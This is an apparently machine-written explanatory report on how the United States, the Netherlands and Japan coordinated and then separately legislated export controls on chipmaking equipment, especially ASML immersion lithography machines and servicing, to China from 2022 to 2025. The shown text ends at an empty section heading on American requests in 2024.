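# Coordination between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment exports to China

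## Why the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan, and what they agreed in January 2023

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. This equipment, which official texts call "semiconductor manufacturing equipment" (SME), makes chips on silicon wafers. Since January 2023 the three countries have restricted these exports under a shared understanding whose text they have never published. The understanding concerns the machines for advanced chips, such as those in supercomputers and AI data centres. American officials give mainly military reasons for the restrictions. They say China uses advanced chips to design nuclear weapons, improve its missiles and run surveillance systems.

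Firms from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the world's chipmaking equipment, and none of the three governments can cut off China's supply alone. The United States imposed restrictions first, in October 2022. By the end of January 2023 it had persuaded the other two to agree, at least in outline, to similar restrictions, and both wrote their own regulations later that year.

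### The machines and their makers

A chip factory builds circuits in many layers. For each layer, a deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film. The factory adds a light-sensitive coating, and a lithography machine prints the circuit pattern on the wafer by shining light through a patterned plate called a mask. An etching tool then cuts the pattern into the film, and inspection tools check for defects and misaligned layers. The whole process can take up to two months and thousands of steps, according to a note for the American Society of International Law, *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023). A factory that lacks any one of these tools cannot finish an advanced chip.

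Different countries lead at different steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated each country's share of 2024 sales from company revenues. In lithography, Dutch firms had 79% of the world market and Japanese firms 17%. In deposition, American firms had 61%, Japanese firms 15% and Dutch firms 11%. In dry etching, American firms had 59% and Japanese firms 29%.

A few companies make most chipmaking equipment. ASML, based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, dominates lithography, and its only serious competitors are Nikon and Canon of Japan. DQIndia's *Who really controls chip supply?* names Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan as the "big three" of deposition and plasma etching, and says KLA, also American, leads in inspection. Lithography is the most expensive step to equip. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts it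 at nearly a quarter of one year's world spending on chipmaking equipment.

Lithography machines differ mainly in the light they use, since shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, rank five kinds in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, which they wrote about a month after the January talks. From most to least advanced, they are:

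1. extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which only ASML makes;
2. argon fluoride immersion, or immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet), which dates from the mid-2000s and puts water between lens and wafer;
3. argon fluoride dry, from the late 1990s, with the same light and no water;
4. krypton fluoride, from the late 1980s;
5. i-line, already common by the mid-1980s.

China's lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, was marketing krypton fluoride and dry argon fluoride machines in early 2023. Allen and Benson judged that its best model was a prototype, more than fifteen years behind the most advanced Dutch and Japanese machines.

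Immersion machines are less advanced than EUV machines, but a factory can use them to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows. The factory splits a dense layer between two or more masks and prints each new set of lines in the gaps left by the last. Every extra pass takes more time and more deposition and etching, and a slight misalignment ruins the chip, so costs rise and yields fall. TSMC of Taiwan still made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, and SMIC, the most advanced Chinese maker of logic chips, reached mass production at 14 nanometres without ever receiving an EUV machine. ("14 nanometres" is the name of a generation of chips, not a measurement of any part of them.) Export controls that covered only EUV machines would therefore have left China a slower and more expensive route to advanced chips.

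### The US rules of October 2022

For decades the United States had tried to keep China about two generations behind in commercial chip technology. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the end of that policy and said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later, on 7 October, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued the new rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

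It set a threshold for each of the main kinds of chip. Logic chips, which do the calculating, count as advanced at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or if they have non-planar transistors, which rise from the surface of the wafer. DRAM, a computer's working memory, counts as advanced at a half-pitch (half the distance from one printed line to the next) of 18 nanometres or less. NAND, the flash memory that stores files, counts as advanced at 128 layers or more.

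Two main equipment controls are based on these thresholds. One is countrywide and requires an exporter to get a licence to send any of eleven listed types of machine, all deposition tools, to any buyer in China, whatever that buyer makes. The other is an end-user control (the Bureau calls it "end-use"), which depends on the factory. It covers every item under US export jurisdiction, even pencils, if the exporter knows that the item is going to a Chinese factory that makes chips beyond the thresholds.

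Allen and Benson illustrate the difference with SMIC. Its 14-nanometre plants need a licence to buy any American equipment. Its 28-nanometre plants can still buy ordinary American machines, but not the eleven listed types. The Bureau applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories, meaning it refuses a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant one. It decides case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries. American citizens and firms also need a licence to supply or service foreign-made equipment for advanced Chinese factories.

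The Bureau of Industry and Security called its new controls "unilateral" and promised to replace them if an international regime adopted equivalents. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it said the Commerce Department had "briefed and consulted" close allies. The extent of that consultation is open to doubt. NBR's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC* quotes Elizabeth Economy, then a China adviser in the same department: "Is the U.S. coordinating, or informing its allies?" The decision was also in tension with the 2018 statute behind the rules, in which, as the Cato Institute pointed out, Congress had declared that "export controls that are multilateral are most effective".

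Allen and Benson give two reasons why the United States imposed controls before its allies did. Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying equipment as fast as they could, so waiting would have let them buy more. The US government also wanted to show allies that it would not ask them to make sacrifices it had refused to make itself.

China was the largest market by revenue for Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, according to CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, and KLA expected the controls to cost it nearly $900 million of revenue in 2023. The Diplomat (2023), which reported KLA's figure, argued that losses on that scale were unlikely to reassure allies whose own firms would face losses next. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) nonetheless argued that the Biden administration had got the timing right.

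### The backfilling argument

Backfilling happens when one country's export controls bar its firms from making certain sales and a foreign supplier makes them instead. Allen and Benson base their argument for allied cooperation on this problem.

Nearly every Chinese chip factory depends on American machines, and in October 2022 the eleven listed types had no foreign substitute. The United States could therefore do serious damage to these factories on its own in the short term. Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out of these niches because they would have had to spend billions or tens of billions of dollars on research to win a small, unprofitable share from entrenched American rivals.

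The controls changed that calculation because, with the Americans shut out, a Dutch or Japanese newcomer could have had the large and growing Chinese market to itself, which might have justified the research. Once established in China, the newcomer could have challenged the American firms elsewhere. The United States would then have given up a major source of revenue and created stronger competitors, with almost no effect on Chinese military technology. Allen and Benson estimate that China alone would have needed decades to replace the forbidden American equipment, but that with Dutch or Japanese help it might have recovered "in as little as a year or two".

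They show no calculation behind either figure, and the shorter one looks fast for machines that, by their own account, had no foreign equivalent and would cost billions to develop. But the likely entrants, Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM International, already sold other deposition tools, as CSET's market shares reflect, and that makes the shorter figure more plausible. The argument also holds if the recovery is slower, since it requires only that Dutch and Japanese engineers develop equivalent machines well before Chinese engineers do.

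Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, had reached the same conclusion before the deal. In *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply*, published in War on the Rocks, she warned that foreign firms would have "a strong commercial incentive to backfill" and expected American chokepoints to weaken over time.

Washington also needed the two countries because of lithography machines, which print patterns on wafers. No American firm competes in this market, so there were no American sales for foreign suppliers to replace. In 2019 the Netherlands and Japan together held more than 99% of the world market, so only their governments could readily stop sales to China.

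American law claims jurisdiction over some foreign goods. The de minimis rule covers a foreign product if controlled American parts exceed a set share of its value, and the foreign direct product rule covers one if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The October rules applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips, but the administration exempted foreign chipmaking tools while it negotiated. Kilcrease said extending the rule to those tools would be the worst outcome for Washington, because allies already resented such claims of jurisdiction as bullying. She recommended exempting any country that adopted similar controls, as the United States had done for 37 countries in its 2022 restrictions on Russia.

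### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not serve

Governments usually coordinate controls on dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses, through the Wassenaar Arrangement. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* describes it as a voluntary forum of 42 states. The members agree on a list of goods, and each undertakes to require export licences for them. They can change the list only by consensus, and Russia is a member. According to Allen and Benson, after Russia invaded Ukraine and was under Western export controls, it made clear that it would veto any revision.

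That left the list as it stood, and it missed immersion machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) covers a lithography machine of this type if its light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Argon fluoride light has a wavelength of exactly 193 nanometres, so it escapes the first test. For the second, the list prescribes a formula:

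smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture, with K = 0.35

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. Water allows a higher aperture than air because it bends light more. The list gives no apertures for particular machines, so the results below use the highest that ASML offered in each class in early 2023.

| Kind of lithography | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature by the formula (nm) | On the list? |
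|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14 | Yes |
| Argon fluoride immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50 | No |
| Argon fluoride dry | 193 | 0.93 | 73 | No |
| Krypton fluoride | 248 | 0.93 | 93 | No |
| i-line | 365 | 0.65 | 197 | No |

For immersion machines the calculation is 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nanometres, just above the 45-nanometre limit. Better lenses would not have brought the figure down to 45, because that requires an aperture of about 1.50. The aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid under the lens, which for water at this wavelength is about 1.44.

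The official formula also assumes a single exposure, so it does not account for repeated patterning. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that immersion machines, dry machines and even some krypton fluoride models can get below 45 nanometres with repeated patterning. Allen and Benson agree that this is possible in theory but doubt that a factory with only old equipment could make advanced chips at a competitive price.

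European Union export controls were no wider than the Wassenaar list, because the EU copies that list into its own regulation. The European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1 of 20 October 2021* (2022) has the same 45-nanometre limit and the same value of K. The Netherlands could use these rules to refuse licences for EUV machines, as it was already doing, but it needed another legal basis to control immersion machines.

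Commentators proposed two legal routes. Allen and Benson pointed to Article 4 of the EU regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods that may serve nuclear weapons or missile programmes. They suspected that American officials kept stressing China's use of supercomputers for weapons partly to remind the Dutch government of this power. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), pointed instead to Article 9, which allows national controls on grounds of public security. Either route would let the Dutch cabinet act without Russia's agreement or a vote of the other EU states. The result would be a plurilateral arrangement, limited to the few states that matter for controlling chipmaking equipment.

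### From the EUV licence to the January talks

By then the United States had been pressing the Netherlands for more than four years. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC, and the Trump administration set out to stop the delivery. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reconstructed the campaign from accounts by unnamed officials and others who knew of it. The Commerce Department first looked for a way to block the sale on its own authority. It audited the machine under the de minimis rule and found that American parts made up less than 25% of its value, too little to give the department jurisdiction, so the administration had to try to persuade the Dutch instead.

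Pentagon officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale of ASML's $150 million machine to China. ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. Shortly afterwards the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, and the machine was not shipped.

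The Dutch foreign ministry would say only that licensing was a matter of sovereign discretion. But DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) quotes the American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, as saying that such technology "does not belong in certain places". The refusal still stands, and Shah, Dey and Peverieri's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (June 2026) reports that ASML denied ever having shipped an EUV machine to China, after the US commerce secretary raised fears that one might have arrived.

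Shipments of immersion machines to China continued throughout. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all adopt a presumption of denial for EUV and immersion lithography. Diplomacy sped up after the October 2022 rules came out. By December, Bloomberg was reporting that the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to join in some form. In January 2023 Biden received Prime Minister Fumio Kishida of Japan and then Rutte, and pressed both for tighter controls. Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington at the end of the month for talks led by Sullivan, which concluded on Friday 27 January.

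### What the three governments agreed

No government announced a deal. The White House spokesman John Kirby thanked the visitors for coming but declined to say whether there was one. One unnamed person confirmed the deal that Sunday, according to *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023). ASML said the same day that it knew no details.

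The Japan Times, citing other anonymous sources, reported that the agreement would extend some of the October controls to Dutch and Japanese companies, including ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron, and that putting it into law could take months. According to press reports that Mayer Brown collected a month later, the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China "at least some immersion lithography machines", and Japan would set similar limits on Nikon.

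Allen and Benson's own sources confirmed that the three governments had agreed to restrict advanced lithography equipment and to prevent the backfilling of American machines. They inferred the rest of their account from the October rules, the two countries' industries and Dutch law. They thought the restrictions most likely covered immersion argon fluoride machines but not dry ones. They expected the deal to cover lithography components as well, and possibly expert advice, though they called that part more speculative. They also expected both allies to treat Chinese-owned factories more strictly than foreign-owned ones, as the Americans do.

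Fear of Chinese retaliation explains most of the secrecy. Beijing had responded mildly to the October rules, with a complaint at the World Trade Organization, but it had a record of using trade to punish smaller economies. Dutch and Japanese firms had much to lose in China. One person close to the talks said the details were withheld because China might retaliate. Rutte told reporters that the material was so sensitive that his government chose to communicate about it "in a very limited way".

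Officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because the parties had yet to settle some details. The word also fit because each ally planned to draft its own measures under its own law instead of adopting the American rules. Japan reportedly did not intend to name China in its regulations.

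## How the understanding became national rules, 2023 to 2025

Japan's rules took effect first, on 23 July 2023, and the Dutch rules followed on 1 September. The United States widened its list that November. All three governments revised their rules again before the end of 2025.

The last column of the table shows whose licence ASML needed, after each change, to ship a new NXT:1980i from the Netherlands to a factory in China. The 1980i is an immersion lithography machine from about the middle of ASML's range, and a Chinese factory can make advanced chips with it through repeated patterning. "Overlay" is the error, in nanometres, in lining up a new pattern with one already printed, so a lower figure is better.

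| In force | Government | Main change | Licence for a 1980i sold to a Chinese factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Eleven types of deposition tool; all American items for advanced factories | None |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment | None |
| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Immersion machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less; some deposition tools | None |
| 17 November 2023 | United States | Longer equipment list; zero de minimis threshold for some lithography machines | American, if the factory makes advanced chips |
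| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | Immersion machines with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Dutch, for any factory |
| 2 December 2024 | United States | Foreign direct product rule for equipment, with the Netherlands and Japan exempt | Dutch, for any factory |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Measuring and inspection tools; more deposition and cleaning tools | Dutch, for any factory |
| 15 November 2025 | European Union | Machines with overlay of 1.50 nm or less join the common EU list | Dutch, for any factory |

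### Japan's 23 items

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued its final list in May 2023. It covers 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection, and eleven of these are deposition tools. Japanese firms compete at most of these steps, so Japan needed a longer list than the Netherlands did.

The rules do not name China. An exporter needs a licence to send a listed machine anywhere, but the kind of licence depends on the destination. A simplified licence can cover many shipments to 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Exports anywhere else, including China, require an individual licence, and officials examine the buyer and the intended use. The ministry can therefore hold up or refuse a sale to SMIC while Japanese firms keep supplying TSMC with little delay. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the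 minister at the time, denied that the measure targeted any particular country.

In 2024 the ministry added scanning electron microscopes for examining chips and technology for the newest transistor design. Another round of additions in 2025 reportedly included more lithography equipment.

### The Dutch regulation of June 2023

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, announced the Dutch controls on 8 March 2023 in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023). She wrote that the Netherlands would propose the controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but that Russia could block them, so the cabinet would also draw up a national list. Talks with unnamed "international partners", she added, had helped to show that this was necessary. She did not mention the United States or China in the letter.

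Schreinemacher also said officials would judge each licence application against three goals: keeping Dutch goods out of weapons and other undesirable uses, avoiding unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The last two goals are broader than the military case that American officials usually made. As written, they would let the Dutch government refuse a licence for a machine that posed no direct military risk.

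The letter promised controls on the "most advanced" immersion machines without defining them. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls*, ASML took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models. Its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed this on 30 June. The Dutch government did not control ASML's older immersion machines, so the 1980i needed no Dutch licence.

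The exact limits are in the official gazette, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). An immersion machine needs a licence if it meets both of these conditions:

- it can print features of 45 nanometres or less;
- its overlay is 1.50 nanometres or less.

The 45-nanometre limit is the same number as on the Wassenaar list, where immersion machines fall outside it. But the Dutch drafters set K in the underlying formula at 0.25 instead of 0.35. An immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 now comes out at 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres, which is within the limit. The best dry machine, with an aperture of 0.93, comes out at about 52 nanometres and stays outside it. The new value of K therefore brings immersion machines as a class within the limit but not dry ones, as Allen and Benson had expected.

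The overlay condition then divides the immersion machines at 1.50 nanometres. The NXT:2000i has an overlay error below that threshold, and the 1980i has one above it. Machines with the smallest overlay error are the best suited to repeated patterning.

The rest of the list covers three kinds of deposition tool: one that grows silicon or silicon-germanium crystal at low temperature, one that lays down the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage, and one that fills very narrow gaps between wires with insulation. It also covers EUV pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off EUV masks, and the equipment to make them. Software, technology and specially designed parts for the listed machines need licences too. The deposition entries affected ASM International, as Bits&amp;Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* noted. The ministry expected 24 licence applications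 at the start and about 20 a year after that.

The Dutch regulation rests on Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation, as Mayer Brown had guessed, and not on Article 4, as Allen and Benson had suspected. (The Dutch regulation's preamble cites an "Article 4", but that is an article of a Dutch decree that puts Article 9 into effect.) Controls under Article 4 of the EU regulation depend on what a particular export may be used for. Article 9 allowed the cabinet to publish a standing list and require a licence for every export on it, without having to show that a given buyer was making weapons. The ministry kept the nuclear argument in the explanatory note, where it wrote that advanced chips could help develop weapons of mass destruction.

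The licence requirement applies to every destination outside the EU but, as Baker McKenzie (2023) explained, not to transfers within it. The Government of the Netherlands described the measure as "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The Dutch trade press nonetheless expected the government to refuse applications for Chinese customers. Bits&Chips also cited a Reuters report that the United States was not satisfied with the Dutch restrictions.

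### The American rule of October 2023

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced its list of eleven deposition tools with a much longer one, which took effect on 17 November. The new list added equipment for etching, heat treatment and cleaning, as well as tools for EUV masks and more kinds of deposition. The Bureau also extended the controls from China and Macau to all countries under an American arms embargo.

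The American list of October 2023 gives some evidence of what the three governments had agreed in private. It includes all six types of equipment on the Dutch list of June 2023, three of them under the same code, and uses the same 1.50-nanometre overlay limit for the best immersion machines. Two governments working separately would be unlikely to produce such similar lists within four months.

The entry for etching tools shows how much the Bureau's choices depended on foreign supply. The Bureau had dropped its control on one kind of plasma etching equipment in 2015 because countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement could supply it. It now controlled a more precise kind of etching equipment, which it said only Wassenaar members could supply.

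The Bureau's lithography controls went further than the Dutch ones. It listed a class of machine with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, which includes the 1980i and the older 1970i. Listing them had little effect by itself, because ASML ships from the Netherlands and the machines contained too few American parts to fall under American jurisdiction. The Commerce Department had met the same obstacle with an EUV machine in the Trump years. This time the Bureau set the de minimis threshold for the class at zero when a machine was going to a factory for advanced chips, so any controlled American part was enough to require an American licence.

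From 17 November 2023, ASML needed a US licence to sell a 1980i to an advanced Chinese factory, but it needed neither a US nor a Dutch licence to sell the same machine to one that made only older chips. After talks with American officials, the company reported that the rule affected "a limited number of advanced production facilities".

The Bureau made an exception to the zero threshold for any machine that the exporting country has put on its own control list. The Bureau reasoned that in such cases it "does not need to impose additional controls". The Netherlands already controlled the NXT:2000i and later models, and the Bureau did not apply the zero threshold to their class at all. Under the exception, the Dutch government could take back licensing of the 1980i by adding it to its own list.

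### The licences revoked around 1 January 2024

The Dutch government still allowed some sales of the machines on its list. Between September 2023 and early February 2024, it granted a few licences to export advanced chipmaking equipment to China. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had recently revoked part of one of these licences, which covered shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023. The change affected "a small number of customers in China".

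The newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad suggested that American officials had asked for the revocation, and a member of parliament, Zeedijk, asked the government about it. In the answers, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024), Geoffrey van Leeuwen, by then the trade minister, neither confirmed nor denied an American request. He would not comment on individual licences or the content of talks with allies, and he declined to say whether the United States had offered anything in return.

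Van Leeuwen said that a risk assessment could lead the government to reverse an earlier decision. The regulation allows the minister to revoke a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy even if the exporter has met every condition. Dutch policy towards China could therefore become stricter without any change to the published list.

### Why The Hague took over the 1980i

The American rule meant that ASML had to apply to Washington for a licence to export a 1980i, while it applied to The Hague for the similar NXT:2000i. ASML struggled to keep up with the separate requirements, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). Members of the Dutch parliament also asked what American licensing of Dutch exports meant for Dutch sovereignty.

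On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government published an amendment in the Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), which took effect the next day. It extended the licence requirement to immersion machines with overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, the same class that the Americans had listed. The exception in the American rule then applied, so ASML had to seek licences for the 1970i and 1980i from the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

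Reinette Klever, the new trade minister, gave only security reasons for the Dutch amendment. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she said that technological advances had increased the risks of exporting these machines. SMIC's success with repeated patterning gives this claim some support. But Washington had acted on the same risk eleven months earlier, and the amendment borrowed American wording on lithography and came a day after the Commerce Department updated its own rules. Reuters called the decision a practical move that should ease tension between the two governments. Regaining control of the licensing probably mattered at least as much as any new assessment of the machines.

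ASML described the amendment as a "technical change" that would not affect its finances, but it legally widened the licence requirement. The United States had required a licence only for sales to advanced factories, while the Netherlands now required one for any buyer outside the EU. A Chinese maker of older chips could buy a 1980i without a licence in August 2024 but needed one in October. The ministry expected only nine applications at first and five a year afterwards, but those figures understate the number of machines because a single licence can cover several shipments.

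Klever told parliament repeatedly that the government was controlling exports, not restricting them. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024), the minister refused to say how many licences were in force for parts for machines in China. An outsider can therefore establish that a 1980i needs a Dutch licence but not how readily the government grants one. (The same rules cover parts and software for machines already delivered, which became a dispute of its own.)

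### The foreign direct product rule and its exemption

While the Dutch were preparing to take over licensing of the 1980i, the United States was considering claiming much broader control over allied equipment. In July 2024, the press reported that the Biden administration had told allies it might use the foreign direct product rule if firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. That rule does not depend on the value of a machine's American parts. Kilcrease had warned in 2022 against extending it to allied equipment.

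The administration applied the rule on 2 December 2024 but exempted equipment exported from the Netherlands and Japan. Equipment from countries without an exemption, such as South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia, came under American control. Washington could therefore control machines from other suppliers, and from the overseas plants of American firms, without confronting the two governments it most needed. The exemption also gave those governments a reason to keep their own controls close to the American ones, since Washington could withdraw it. In 2026, members of Congress proposed ending the exemption.

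On the same day, the United States imposed restrictions on 140 companies, including leading Chinese chip firms. Fortune (2024) reported that ASML expected exports of its high-end DUV machines to be affected if the Netherlands imposed similar restrictions. A 1980i shipped from the Netherlands still needed only a Dutch licence.

### The Dutch extensions of 2025

The Dutch government followed part of the American update six weeks later. On 15 January 2025 it published the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) in the Staatscourant, and the rules took effect on 1 April. According to Tom's Hardware, unnamed sources said the new measures closely matched American policy.

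The amendment added equipment that finds defects of 21 nanometres or less on patterned wafers, and some tools that measure alignment to within half a nanometre. Van Gerven (2025) pointed out in *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* that leading-edge factories look for defects smaller than 10 nanometres. The control therefore also covers inspection tools well short of the best. The government also added more deposition and cleaning tools, and software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks.

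Another new entry directly affects the 1980i. It covers equipment that raises the number of wafers a controlled lithography machine can process per hour by at least 1%. A faster machine makes up for part of the extra time that repeated patterning takes. The entry allowed the government to control upgrades that increase a machine's output without improving its resolution or overlay.

On 15 November 2025, part of the Dutch list became European law. The European Commission added machines with overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less to the common EU list, along with EUV pellicles and the three kinds of deposition tool from 2023. The Dutch government removed the same items from its national list in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). In 2023, Schreinemacher had doubted that other member states would be quick to copy the Dutch controls, since few of them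 had such equipment.

The 1980i and the inspection tools stayed on the Dutch national list. This may leave a gap for used machines. Every EU member state must now require a licence to export an NXT:2000i, but the Dutch rule on the 1980i covers only exports from the Netherlands. If a chipmaker elsewhere in the EU sold a used 1980i to China, it would need a licence only if its own country had chosen to apply the Dutch control.

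### Where the three systems still differed

By the end of 2025 the three lists overlapped heavily on the most advanced machines, but each government still concentrated on what its own firms made. The Dutch list was strongest on lithography and a few kinds of deposition. The Japanese list covered more production steps, and the American list was the most detailed on deposition and etching.

The rules differed more in how they treated buyers. The American end-user control covers even unlisted tools sold to an advanced Chinese factory, while the Dutch regulation covers only listed products. Klever told parliament that the measures apply to products and not to companies. ASML's dry lithography machines are on no Dutch list, so the Dutch rules would let it sell one to SMIC's most advanced plant, while the American rules would stop Applied Materials from selling that plant a basic deposition tool.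 For a plant making older chips, the Dutch rules could be the stricter ones, because the 1980i needs a Dutch licence there while many American machines need none.

The American rules also differed in limiting what citizens could do for advanced Chinese factories. In comments on the October 2022 rules, one respondent complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that no ally had placed similar limits on its nationals. The Bureau responded by adjusting its rule so that Americans could more easily work for companies based in allied countries.

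Only the United States published a presumption of denial for license applications, though it decides case by case on listed machines going to older factories. The Netherlands decides every application case by case, and Japan examines each sale to China individually. Either ally could refuse licenses as often as the United States does, or much less often, without changing its regulations.

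## Servicing, remaining sales and the evidence on effectiveness, 2023 to 2025

A ban on selling new machines doesn't stop a factory from using those it already owns. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres estimate in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that China has several hundred immersion lithography machines and bought about 90 of them in 2024. ASML's engineers help keep these machines running. In 2024 the United States began pressing the Netherlands and Japan to stop this kind of servicing.

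### What servicing involves

An immersion machine's two moving stages position each wafer under the lens to within a fraction of a nanometre, while the machine processes around 330 wafers an hour. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times warned that the smallest misalignment can cause a chain of errors. Engineers therefore regularly recalibrate the machine, replace key parts and update its software. ASML has the special tools and knowledge for this work, according to Domino Theory's *Dutch Aim to Create Strategic Autonomy With Chip Gear Export Controls*.

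ASML also uses diagnostic data to plan maintenance before a machine fails. ASML's *Customer support* puts the cost of a stopped machine at up to thousands of euros a minute. According to TrendForce, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed in July 2024 that the company's employees worked inside Chinese customers' factories. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing.

Estimates of how long a factory could run without the manufacturer's servicing are rough. In CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), Michelle Nie and two co-authors write that ASML's machines need the company's maintenance about every six months, and that a cutoff would "significantly degrade" those in China within a year. The six-month figure comes from one unnamed expert. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, drawing on a Bloomberg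 report from August 2024, suggested that some machines could become unusable in 2025.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees. *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026) reports that at an event in November 2026 he guaranteed that if ASML left, someone else would immediately service the machines under another brand. He said this had already happened to other toolmakers' machines, and the factories were still running. In 2024 he had warned that ASML would no longer know where its machines were or what customers were doing with them. The company also fears that Chinese firms doing the maintenance would learn enough to copy its machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking*.

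Fouquet has a commercial interest in this argument, because servicing brings ASML steady income. But American firms' experience gives it some support. They had to stop servicing advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, and SMIC was still making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei in 2023. However, SMIC still had ASML's help with lithography throughout, so its record does not show what would happen without that help. TrendForce reported that Applied Materials expected to lose $400 million of revenue in its 2025 financial year from halted servicing in China.

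Both sides could be partly right, because a machine can keep running while its overlay error grows. The growing error would do more harm to 7-nanometre chips, which need repeated patterning, than to 28-nanometre chips. A service ban might therefore reduce China's output of advanced chips without stopping many machines.

Knowing how to repair a lithography machine is not enough to copy it, because a mechanic who can realign the wafer stage still cannot make the lens. ASML buys its lenses and mirrors from a single supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, and has told investors that it could not stay in business without them. Nie and her co-authors add that China has few top lithography engineers, so any who repair old machines have less time to develop new ones.

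### Who can forbid it

The American limits of October 2022 on servicing advanced Chinese factories apply to people, covering an American engineer who works for ASML but not a Dutch colleague. The foreign direct product rule does not clearly close that gap because, according to Domino Theory, it does not explicitly cover services.

The Dutch restriction applies to goods and know-how. In September 2024 the foreign ministry confirmed that ASML needs a licence to send Chinese customers spare parts and software updates for any machine on the Dutch list, even one sold before the listing, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. When the government listed the 1970i and 1980i that month, it also gained control over much of their servicing. Work that involves no listed part, software or know-how still appears to need no licence, and neither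 does servicing dry lithography machines.

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the trade ministry license exports of listed goods and transfers of the related technology. The ministry can therefore refuse to license parts and technical know-how for listed equipment.

### The American requests of 2024

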